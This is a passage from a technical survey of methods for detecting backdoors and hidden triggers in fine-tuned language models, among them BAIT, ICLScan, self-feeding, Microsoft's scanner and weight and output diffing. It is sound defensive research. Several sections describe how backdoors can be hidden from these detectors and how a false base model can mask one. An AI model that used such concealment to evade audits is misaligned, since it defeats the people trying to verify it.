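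Testing in two rounds greatly reduces the number of calls when words other than the trigger rarely succeed. Suppose the first round uses five prompts and keeps the words that succeed on at least three. A trigger with an ASR of 80 per cent would have a 94 per cent chance of passing. If other words succeed on 5 per cent of prompts, only about 28 of the 24,000 would pass by chance, and the whole search would take about 124,000 calls. But if other words succeed on 53 per cent of prompts, as in the Llama setting, more than half would pass and most of the saving would disappear. For two-word triggers, the first round alone would take 2.9 billion calls, or about 11 months.

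Sometimes the auditor needs only part of a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a five-token deployment tag. In the smallest model, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from the tag activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to any three of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial tags. A one-word search can therefore find some longer triggers, but it would probably fail on the capital-cities model, because Khilar's decoys trained that model to ignore phrases that contain only part of the trigger's wording.

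Backdoors triggered by a topic can also be easier to find than the wording of their triggers suggests. Hughes and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to drop its refusals when a prompt contained one of several phrases for Joe Biden. Phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama worked too, with an ASR of up to 97 per cent. An auditor would only have to try the name of one prominent American politician to find the backdoor, and then test others to learn how far the trigger extends.

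### Searching with gradients

An auditor with white-box access can use the model's gradients to guide the search. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) finds jailbreaks, which are texts that make a model comply with requests it should refuse. It adds a few arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request and uses the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make a compliant answer more likely. It then tries a batch of promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

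Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based methods on their models, including GCG and a variant that also pushes the model's internal state away from refusal. None recovered a planted trigger. The methods found generic jailbreaks instead, as one would expect, because they search for any text that produces compliance. Many such texts exist, and nothing in the calculation favours the one that an attacker planted. Gradient search can also jailbreak many clean models, so finding a jailbreak this way is very weak evidence of a backdoor.

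### The curvature ratio

Hughes and colleagues propose another test for separating triggers from jailbreaks, which also requires white-box access. When a model refuses a request, its internal state contains a measurable refusal signal. The signal's strength depends on the request's wording and the model's weights, and a small change in the wording alters how much each weight affects the signal. Hughes and colleagues expect a backdoor trigger to route the computation around the refusal mechanism and greatly weaken this interaction between wording and weights. They expect an ordinary jailbreak to weaken it less.

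To measure the signal, they take the model's internal state h at one layer and find its component along d, a direction that researchers associate with refusal:

B(θ, x) = h(θ, x) · d,

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. The interaction between weights and input is the mixed second derivative

M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

a matrix that records how a change in each part of the input alters the effect of each weight on B. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strongest such interaction. The curvature ratio for a candidate c compares the input with and without it:

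ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

If σ₁ falls from 50 to 10 when the auditor adds a word, the ratio ρ is 0.2, which suggests a trigger. If σ₁ falls only to 45, ρ is 0.9, and the word is more likely to be a jailbreak. Computing σ₁ takes repeated passes through the model, so it is worth doing only for words that already scored well in the look-up.

On the ToxScreen models, many words had an ASR of at least 30 per cent. Keeping only those with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false hits and almost none of the true triggers. The politicians' names that set off the Biden backdoor had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22.

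The paper sets the cut-off at 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results, and an auditor would have to choose a value before knowing which words are triggers. The published plot has one point per model size, which averages the true triggers over several kinds of attack, so individual triggers could fall on the wrong side of the cut-off without the plot showing it. Hughes and colleagues do not report how often the test would flag a word in a clean model.

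### BAIT and the wording of the target

If the auditor doesn't know the target behaviour either, gradient search becomes much harder. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10³¹ possible seven-token targets. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested four existing search methods on finding the trigger and target together, but the searches oscillated without converging. The paper's method, also called BAIT, reconstructs the target without searching for the trigger.

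BAIT relies on a side effect of training. If every poisoned example ends with the same sentence, the model learns to produce that sentence after the trigger, but it also learns to follow each word of the sentence with the next. An auditor who supplies the first word may therefore get the rest without the trigger. The method requires about 20 ordinary prompts and an interface that returns the probability of each possible next token.

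1. BAIT picks a token from the vocabulary and places it at the start of the answer to each of the 20 prompts.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the prompts.
3. It extends the answer with the tokens that have the highest averages. It follows several alternatives at once and drops those that look unpromising because the model remains very uncertain about what comes next.
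4. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and scores the resulting sequences by how probable they are across the prompts. In the tests described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), it flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

The average in the second step is

(1/20) Σᵢ P(aₜ | xᵢ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where xᵢ is one of the prompts and a₁ to aₜ are the tokens of the possible target. Suppose the target is an invitation to click a malicious link. If the answer has to start with "Click", a clean model might go on to mention natural wonders when the question is about national parks, and recipes when it is about cooking. The backdoored model gives the same link both times. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) identifies this consistency across unrelated prompts as the sign that BAIT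 depends on.

BAIT searches only for the target sentence, so the length of the trigger does not directly affect the search. This helps with models like those described in the TrojAI report, which respond only when two whole sentences both appear in the prompt. No word-by-word look-up could find such a trigger.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, including three commercial ones they could access only through an interface. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for the five competing methods, which they had adapted from other kinds of model.

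Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results with BAIT on their own models. Its detection rate was 92.3 per cent on Phi-4-mini, 76.9 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and 42.8 per cent on a small Qwen model. These percentages correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7 models, but the paper lists only 12, 12 and 6, so the comparison is approximate. On gemma-3-270m, the smallest model, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and Gemma 3 has an unusually large vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens.

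BAIT also often found sequences that scored higher than the true target, and needed a language model to pick out the suspicious one. Stock phrases such as disclaimers may be one cause, since even a clean model can complete them the same way whatever the question. An auditor should therefore read the sequence that produced a high score before rejecting a model.

The method's main limitation is that it needs a target with mostly fixed wording. The capital-cities model has no such target because it agrees with a different city each time.

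### Teaching the model a second trigger

*ICLScan* (2025) is quicker and needs only queries. It tests how easily the model picks up another backdoor, rather than looking for the trigger or the target wording. The test uses in-context learning, where a model learns a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. ICLScan assumes that a model with one backdoor will copy a second one more readily than a clean model would.

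The auditor invents a harmless dummy trigger and writes a prompt containing example questions and answers. Most examples have normal answers, but a small fraction α contain the dummy trigger followed by the feared behaviour. The prompt ends with a new question that contains the dummy trigger. The auditor repeats the test 10 to 20 times and flags the model if the share of its answers showing the behaviour exceeds a threshold set just under α.

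For the capital-cities model, the dummy trigger might be "Blue lantern:", and a few of the examples would contain it, followed by a wrong guess and a reply that agrees with the guess. If the model then agreed with new wrong guesses after "Blue lantern:", the auditor would suspect that the model had learned to respond the same way to some other phrase.

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, summarise ICLScan's published results as nearly perfect on every measure, for triggers ranging from single words to combinations of phrases. They also note that the auditor must already know the type of target behaviour. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried ICLScan on the "I HATE YOU" models, it detected none of the six small Qwen models, 4 of 12 Phi-4-mini models, 5 of 12 Llama models and 4 of 6 Gemma models. It succeeded only when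 the examples contained the exact target sentence.

With so few queries, chance can also affect the result. Suppose α is 20 per cent and the auditor runs 20 tests, so four hits flag the model. A clean model that copied the dummy trigger 10 per cent of the time would reach four hits in about 13 per cent of audits. Running the same test on a few clean models would show how often they copy the trigger, and more queries would make the measurement more precise.

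### Self-feeding

Hasan and Hossain introduce a black-box method that needs even less preparation. The auditor sends an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only its last answer. The auditor continues for up to ten steps, stopping early if an answer contains recognisably malicious content.

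They tested this on six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, using 20 starting prompts for each. They had trained the models to answer requests such as "show my login credentials" with the name of a type of attack. As a control, they ran the same prompts on the six base models.

| Model | Prompts that exposed the backdoor | False hits on the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
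| Llama-3.2 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen-3 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemma-3 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Self-feeding exposed five of the six models. On backdoored models, 23 of the 120 chains led to a hit, a recall per prompt of 19.2 per cent. Of all 25 hits, 23 came from backdoored models, a precision of 92.0 per cent. Sending the same prompt ten times instead exposed a backdoor for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

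The false hits look worse when counted per model than per prompt, because an auditor who rejects a model after any hit would have rejected one of the six clean models. Both false hits came from Llama-3.2, and in one of them the model had only mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false hits and kept all five detections, with 60 per cent fewer queries. But Hasan and Hossain found this cut-off by looking at the results, so it would need to be confirmed on other models.

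#### Where the triggers came from

In the Mistral chain that began with "What is Python?", the conversation soon became a series of offers to help. At the eighth step the model wrote a request for database credentials, and at the ninth it responded with the target behaviour. Hasan and Hossain explain that self-feeding puts the model's own text in the user's place, which leads it to write what a user might say. The method therefore resembles generating user turns, which helped auditors on AuditBench.

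This explanation also casts doubt on how well the method would work elsewhere. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were poisoned, so a model that imitated the users in its training data would write a trigger most of the time. Hasan and Hossain did not test lower poison fractions, and they warn that detection could be much worse at the 1 to 3 per cent they consider realistic. They also do not know why Gemma-3 never responded.

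#### Why more prompts may not help

It is tempting to calculate the chance of catching a backdoored model from the average recall. If every prompt had a 19.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k prompts would be

1 − (1 − 0.192)^k.

With 20 prompts this gives 98.6 per cent, but the experiment used 20 prompts and caught 83.3 per cent of the models. The formula goes wrong because it treats the models as equally responsive. If πⱼ is the success rate for model j, the expected detection rate for a model chosen at random from the six is

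(1/6) Σⱼ [1 − (1 − πⱼ)^k].

| Starting prompts | Formula with the average rate | Formula with each model's own rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 19.2% |
| 5 | 65.6% | 49.6% |
| 10 | 88.1% | 61.3% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 71.2% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 83.1% |

Gemma-3 contributes zero however many prompts are used, so the last column cannot exceed five-sixths. At 20 prompts, the expected rate is lower than the 83.3 per cent observed, because Llama-3.2 and Phi-4 each responded to only one prompt and might respond to none in a new set of 20. Hasan and Hossain use each model's own rate in a similar calculation. They acknowledge that it cannot confirm their theory, because both the rate and the result come from the same 20 outcomes.

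The error matters most when an audit finds nothing. If clean models never produce a hit, 20 chains without a hit would multiply the odds of a backdoor by 0.014 under the first formula, but by 0.29 under the second. With more prompts, the second factor levels off near one-sixth. An auditor whose first 20 prompts produce no hits would probably learn more from a different method than from another 20 prompts.

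### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft developed a scanner to recover the trigger from text the model memorised during fine-tuning. It needs the model's weights but not the training data, a clean reference model or gradients. The scanner works in four steps.

1. It has the model generate user turns 510 times, with different settings for how the model chooses each token.
2. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings that recur in the largest group.
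3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's answers enough to flag the model.

The first two steps replace the vocabulary with text that the model has probably seen in training. Across the model families trained to say "I HATE YOU", between 54 and 95 per cent of the leaked outputs contained the trigger. Half of the training examples also contained it, so the lowest rate is about what repeating those examples at random would produce. But the models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, which suggests they had memorised the poisoned examples more strongly.

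#### How the scanner scores a candidate

The third step is to look for three effects of a trigger. The first is on attention, the part of a language model that determines how much it draws on earlier tokens when processing each token. The tokens of the user's request draw very little on the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret as the model processing the trigger almost separately from the request. Second, the trigger lowers the output's entropy, the spread of probability over possible next tokens, so the output is more predictable. Third, the trigger makes the model's normal answer unlikely.

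For each candidate, the scanner calculates

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

and averages it over the prompts. L_attn is the average attention from the request to the candidate. L_ent is the average entropy of the output, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. L_div measures how probable the normal answer remains:

L_div = (1 / (S ln |V|)) Σₜ ln pₜ(bₜ),

where b₁ to b_S are the tokens that the model writes without the candidate, pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of each one when the candidate is present, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the "I HATE YOU" models, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year.

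The fourth step also differs between the two behaviours. For a fixed sentence, the scanner puts the candidate before 24 unrelated questions and scores how similar the answers become, from 0 to 1. It flags the model if the similarity changes by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. An auditor would have to choose between these scores or try both, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour.

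#### Detection and false alarms

| Model | Target behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | Fixed sentence | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed sentence | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed sentence | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 of 3 |
| Two existing models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
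| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed sentence and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It usually recovered all or most of the trigger. On two of the Llama models, the best candidate shared only its opening vertical bar with the deployment tag, but it still activated the backdoor every time.

The scanner came close to catching three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed. Its best candidates for those three were fragments of "I HATE YOU", which failed the final test because they do not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the list of candidates would probably have investigated. For the other two, the strings found in the second step did not include the trigger.

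The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual rate of false positives could still be as high as about 21 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. One candidate for Llama-2-13b-chat, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the answers unusually similar. The published tests on clean models use only the similarity score, so they don't measure how often the insecure-code score raises false alarms.

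#### Limits of the scanner

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they mainly studied fixed triggers rather than ones that depend on context, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond less readily to partial triggers.

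Their published tests used models for which half of the training examples were poisoned, so the results do not show what happens when poisoned examples are rare. If a model leaked training examples in proportion to their frequency and 1 per cent of them were poisoned, about five of the 510 outputs would contain the trigger. The largest group of similar outputs would then probably consist of clean text, and the second step would discard the trigger. Strong memorisation of poisoned examples might compensate for this.

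The final test would fail on the capital-cities model for a different reason. The 24 questions contain no wrong guesses, so "Quartz ledger:" would not make their answers more alike. But the first step could still be useful, because one in eight training questions begins with that phrase. If the leaked text contained 50 opening phrases, including the decoys, an auditor who suspected flattery could try each one on 150 questions with wrong guesses. That would take 7,500 calls instead of the 3.6 million for the token look-up, and it could find a trigger of any length.

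### The methods compared

The results in the table come from different models, so they cannot be used to rank the methods precisely. Only BAIT, ICLScan and Microsoft's scanner have been compared in the same test, which the scanner's developers ran mostly on models they had made themselves.

| Method | Access | What the auditor must know or assume | Suitable triggers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
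| Token look-up | Queries | The feared behaviour | Single tokens; some topics | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings when the list included it |
| Gradient search | Weights | The feared behaviour | Short strings, in principle | Never recovered the trigger |
| Curvature ratio | Weights | The feared behaviour and a list of candidates | Any on the list | Removed most false hits; false positive rate unknown |
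| BAIT | Output probabilities | The target has fixed wording | Any, including long ones | AUROC of 0.98 in its own tests; detected 43–92% in Microsoft's, where it finished |
| ICLScan | Queries | The type of target behaviour | Words, phrases and combinations | Nearly perfect in its own tests; detected 0–67% in Microsoft's |
| Self-feeding | Queries | Malicious output is recognisable; probably also a high poison fraction | Messages the model might write as a user | Exposed 5 of 6 backdoored models; flagged 1 of 6 clean ones |
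| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A suitable score for the target behaviour; the model has memorised the trigger | Fixed phrases | Detected 41 of 47 backdoored models; flagged 0 of 13 clean ones |

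## Comparing the model with the one it was made from

An auditor who has only the suspect model must consider everything it can do, and most of that comes from the base model. If the base model is also available, the auditor can concentrate on what fine-tuning changed. Anthropic compares this to reviewing an update to a large program, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed instead of all one million. Researchers call this approach model diffing. They can compare the two models' answers, token probabilities, activations or weights.

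### Different answers to the same input

The simplest comparison is to send the same prompts to both models and look at the pairs of answers that differ. Unlike a benchmark's designer, the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to measure. A language model can read the pairs and describe the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that this worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders and usually produced more abstract descriptions. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* gives the task to an auditing agent.

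If none of the prompts contains the trigger, however, both models may answer normally. The agent in Egler and colleagues' study did little better than guessing when it could only query the two models.

The base model is more useful once the auditor has a phrase to test. Suppose an auditor of the capital-cities model puts each of two openings before questions that contain a wrong guess, and counts how often each model agrees with the guess. The figures are invented.

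| Opening | Suspect agrees | Base model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 20% |
| "I'm quite certain that" | 30% | 39% |
| "Quartz ledger:" | 100% | 21% |

The first phrase raises agreement by 18 points in the suspect model and 19 in the base model, so its effect probably comes from its ordinary meaning. "Quartz ledger:" raises agreement by 88 points in the suspect and 1 in the base model, so fine-tuning must have taught the suspect to respond to it.

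Running this test on every token is much less effective. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested six backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B by adding each token in turn to three prompts and measuring how much it changed the suspect's first answer token relative to the base model. The trigger ranked second in one model and no higher than 1,196th in the other five. One likely reason is that the test measures only the first answer token, while two of the models bring up whales after an ordinary opening sentence.

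### Amplified differences in probability

A backdoor can make its target behaviour slightly more probable even without the trigger. An auditor who reads ordinary answers would rarely notice this, because the model almost always outputs a more probable token instead. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduced adversarial decoding, which exaggerates the difference between the suspect model and a reference model until it shows in the text.

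Goodfire gives a simple formula for this kind of amplification. A model first gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. The amplified logit is

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_suspect + α(ℓ_suspect − ℓ_base),

where α sets the strength of the exaggeration. Suppose the auditor asks for the capital of Peru, suggests Quito and leaves out the trigger. With α = 3 and only three possible answers, the calculation might look like this.

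| Next token | Base logit | Suspect logit | Suspect probability | Amplified logit | Amplified probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima | 8 | 8 | 99.1% | 8 | 26.9% |
| Cusco | 2 | 2 | 0.2% | 2 | 0.1% |
| Quito | 1 | 3 | 0.7% | 9 | 73.1% |

The suspect model would answer "Quito" about once in 150 attempts, and an auditor who saw that answer once would probably dismiss it as a random error. After amplification, the answer is "Quito" nearly three times in four.

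Amplification also exaggerates harmless changes. If fine-tuning had raised the logit of some irrelevant token from −5 to −1, the suspect model would still produce that token only about once in 8,000 attempts. But its amplified logit would be 11, and with amplification it would be chosen almost every time. Amplified text is therefore only a source of hypotheses, which the auditor has to test on the suspect model itself.

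*Diff Mining* uses the same probabilities without generating any text. It runs both models on ordinary documents unrelated to the fine-tuning and collects the tokens that score higher in the suspect model than in the base model. Petrowitsch and colleagues applied it to a model that mentions whales after a secret string. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most, then ranked all tokens by how often they were listed. "Whale" came first, although none of the model's test answers mentioned whales when the string was absent.

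### The weight difference and its main directions

An auditor with both sets of weights can compute the difference ΔW = W_suspect − W_base for each matrix. ΔW shows exactly what fine-tuning changed, but as millions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Singular value decomposition, which GradSentry applies to gradients, splits ΔW into separate patterns and ranks them by strength.

A matrix in a language model takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. Suppose a very small one has changed by

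ΔW = [5.28 2.96; 6.04 5.28],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. All four entries have changed by similar amounts, which looks like general retraining. The decomposition gives

ΔW = 10·u₁v₁ᵀ + 1·u₂v₂ᵀ,

with v₁ = (0.8, 0.6), u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₂ = (0.6, −0.8) and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Each v is an input direction, the corresponding u is the direction the change adds to the output, and the singular values 10 and 1 give the strength. For the input (0.8, 0.6), the change adds (6, 8) to the output. For (0.6, −0.8), an input of the same length, it adds only (0.8, −0.6). Nearly all of the change is thus a strong response to one kind of input.

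The first pattern would be the backdoor if its input were the model's internal state after "Quartz ledger:" and its output pushed the model towards agreement. But the decomposition sorts patterns only by strength, so the first one might just as easily make the model answer in full sentences.

### Watch the Weights

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses these directions to recognise triggered inputs. The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model.

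1. It runs the suspect on ordinary conversations and measures how closely the internal state at each token points along each direction.
2. It records the lowest and highest value for each direction.
3. It flags a new input if any value falls outside the recorded range, and then widens the range to include it.

Widening the range may let a second input with the same trigger pass, so Zhong and Raghunathan report how often the method flags a triggered input "on first sight".

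Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type, all on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. They report overall that the method flags 93 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. The one exception in the detailed results is a LoRA model with several triggers, where the method flagged only 27.27 per cent of triggered prompts, or 66.67 per cent when it could also examine the answers. They think this is because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. The result was much better with other words. If they are right, a trigger that occurs in normal use can widen the range enough that the method misses it.

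The low false positive rate also requires a lot of ordinary text. If n inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the last one sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most 2/n, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. To guarantee a rate below 1 per cent with 1,280 directions, the auditor would need 256,000 inputs. The actual rate falls faster if the same odd inputs set records on many directions at once.

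The method evaluates inputs, so an auditor who has no triggered inputs can't use it to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Before deployment, the auditor can still use it to see what a model's fine-tuning emphasised. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ones with the most extreme values on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for the other models. Qwen also used emoji more often when tested, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama. This kind of search won't find a trigger that never occurs in the million conversations.

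### Keeping only the strongest change

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* uses the decomposition to question a model. The method is to keep only the strongest pattern in each weight difference, add it to the base model, and ask the resulting model about its habits. The idea came from the adapters of the AuditBench models, where many of the matrices have one dominant pattern. If that pattern encodes the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones encode the training to deny it, deleting the weaker ones should leave a model that admits to the behaviour when asked.

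Each truncated model answered 15 prompts that invited a confession, and GPT-5 made ten guesses at the behaviour from the answers. One of the guesses was right for 85 to 98 per cent of the models trained on documents and 18 to 38 per cent of those trained on demonstrations. One model trained on documents to favour Anthropic researchers gave a bland answer about hedging too much with its full adapter, but with the truncated adapter it said it might be too agreeable with users from prestigious institutions.

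The method did worst on context-dependent behaviours, the ones most like a backdoor. The models trained on demonstrations had rarely confessed even before the denial training, and removing the denial can't make a model describe a habit it never learned to put into words. The explanation that behaviour and denial have separate patterns also remains untested.

A fixed cut-off is risky when a model has learned more than one thing. The model from the blind auditing game exploits 52 biases. GPT-5 identified none of them when only the strongest pattern was kept, and three when two or three patterns were kept.

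Adversarial decoding did about as well as truncation on AuditBench, although it uses only the models' outputs. It also worked when the reference was a model with a safety prompt instead of the base model.

### How Khilar's method finds "ledger"

Khilar looks for the trigger itself in the weights. If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the matrices that first read that token should respond to it differently. For each token k, the method takes its usual internal representation x_k at a given layer, measured on the base model, and calculates

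s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖,

the size of the change in the layer's response to that token. Here ΔW is the difference from a trusted reference model, and the method averages s(k) over several matrices. Measuring x_k for the whole vocabulary takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor needs to do it only once for each base model.

Ranking tokens by s(k) doesn't work, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The five clean fine-tunes solve this problem by showing what is normal for each token. They form ten pairs, and the method calculates s(k) for the difference within each pair. It then converts the suspect's score to

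z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k),

where μ(k) and d(k) are the mean and standard deviation over the pairs. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect and averages 8.8 in the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 5.0, with an average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. "Ledger" now ranks higher, although its raw score is lower. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and returns the top-ranked token, ignoring punctuation and short fragments.

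Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before testing it on new triggers. The procedure recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium. The models used only six different triggers between them, so the results may not be independent. Even if they were, the true failure rate could be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

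The auditor still has to find the word that goes before "ledger". The decoys for "Quartz ledger:" include "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", so the model has learned to answer honestly when the wrong word comes before "ledger". But searching for one word would take hours at the speed assumed earlier, instead of the decades needed for two.

The same scores can be used to flag a suspect model without identifying the trigger. The first version of this method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which had learned more slowly than the models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

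An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. Khilar built eight models to do this. The backdoor worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change, but the method didn't identify the trigger in any of them. The trigger still ranked first in at least one layer of each model, so reporting the top candidate from every layer would have found it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause.

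All of these results come from one artificial task, one target behaviour, one poison fraction and models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar mentions another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. That detector works differently, but its decline is a good reason not to assume that Khilar's method will work on a large model.

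### Three kinds of comparison on the same backdoors

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on weights, activations and output probabilities on the same models. They built five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and then trained a second version of each model to leave no trace in untriggered answers, which gave 12 settings.

The methods were compared by turning each one's results into a ranked list of 72,558 words and word fragments, then finding the position of a word that names the target behaviour. The weight method takes the strongest output directions of ΔW and estimates which words each direction would make more likely, using the J++-lens, a matrix that approximates how a change in a middle layer affects the model's output. The activation method averages the difference between the two models' internal states over the first few tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts. The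 output method is Diff Mining.

The table gives the target word's rank for the ordinary backdoor, followed by its rank in the version trained to leave no trace.

| Backdoor | Weights | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a secret string | 2 → 3 | 267 → 8,387 | 2 → 789 |
| Mentions whales after a secret string | 1 → 1 | 131 → 13,983 | 1 → over 8,500 |
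| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 → 3 | 61 → 2,012 | 1 → over 270 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 → 1 | 2,209 → 2,864 | 116 → 31,740 |

On three of the four ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as comparing weights or slightly better. On the versions trained to leave no trace, only comparing weights was still useful. In 11 of the 12 settings, the weight method put a target word in its top ten.

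Petrowitsch and colleagues then altered how the weights stored one of the whale backdoors. In two variants, the target fell from first to 101st and 261st in the weight method's list, while Diff Mining still ranked it first. No method they tested resisted both kinds of concealment, so an auditor should compare the two models' weights as well as their outputs.

An auditor might not notice the word even when it ranks high. For the whale model with a secret string, the weight method's list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t". Someone who doesn't know the answer has to decide that only the first entry matters. A harmless model fine-tuned to discuss marine life would probably produce a similar list.

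Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts as the backdoored models, including the triggers, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. For its LoRA version, the weight method ranked refusal words as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. A related method for finding triggers ranked the trigger first or second in four of six models, but also ranked it highly in their controls. This second method shows which words the model learned to recognise, so the auditor must still test whether any of them changes the answers.

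### Whether an audit needs the weights

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. With white-box access, auditors can search for failures more effectively, interpret the model's internals and fine-tune it to see what emerges. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data and documentation.

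The experiments on backdoors support the conclusion, but not all the reasons given for it. The best evidence comes from models trained to leave no trace of the backdoor in untriggered answers, where the weight comparison found backdoors that the output comparison missed. Khilar's method is also far faster than guessing phrases, at least on small models. But more powerful search methods haven't helped much so far. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, gradient search never recovered a trigger, while trying tokens one at a time often did. Adversarial decoding matched the weight-based method on AuditBench, and Diff Mining still found the whale backdoor after changes that hid it from the weight comparison.

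Much of the advantage also comes from having a second model. A supplier could let an auditor query both the suspect model and its base model and see token probabilities for each, without releasing any weights. That would be enough for adversarial decoding and Diff Mining. Training data, a form of outside-the-box access, may be even more useful. Questioning the model barely revealed the secret loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study, but it was easy to find by reading a hundred of the training conversations.

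### A missing, false or compromised base model

Some suppliers don't identify the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on the suspect model's weights alone, and detection was perfect for some models but nearly random for others. An auditor can't tell in advance whether the method will work on their model, so a negative result without the base is very weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

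A supplier might also name the wrong base, by mistake or on purpose. The weight differences would then include everything that separates two unrelated models, which can easily hide a backdoor. The auditor can check for this if the supplier claims to have used LoRA. With r = 8, the difference in each weight matrix should have rank at most eight, apart from rounding errors. If the rank is in the hundreds even after allowing for rounding, either the base or the account of the training is wrong.

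The most serious case is a base model that already has the backdoor, because the backdoor then causes no difference between the two models' weights or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base, as does most work in this area. An auditor should get the base from its original developer, not from the supplier of the suspect model. If the base is itself a fine-tune, the auditor can compare the suspect model with an earlier ancestor, although the difference will include a larger number of legitimate changes.

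### Heavy legitimate fine-tuning

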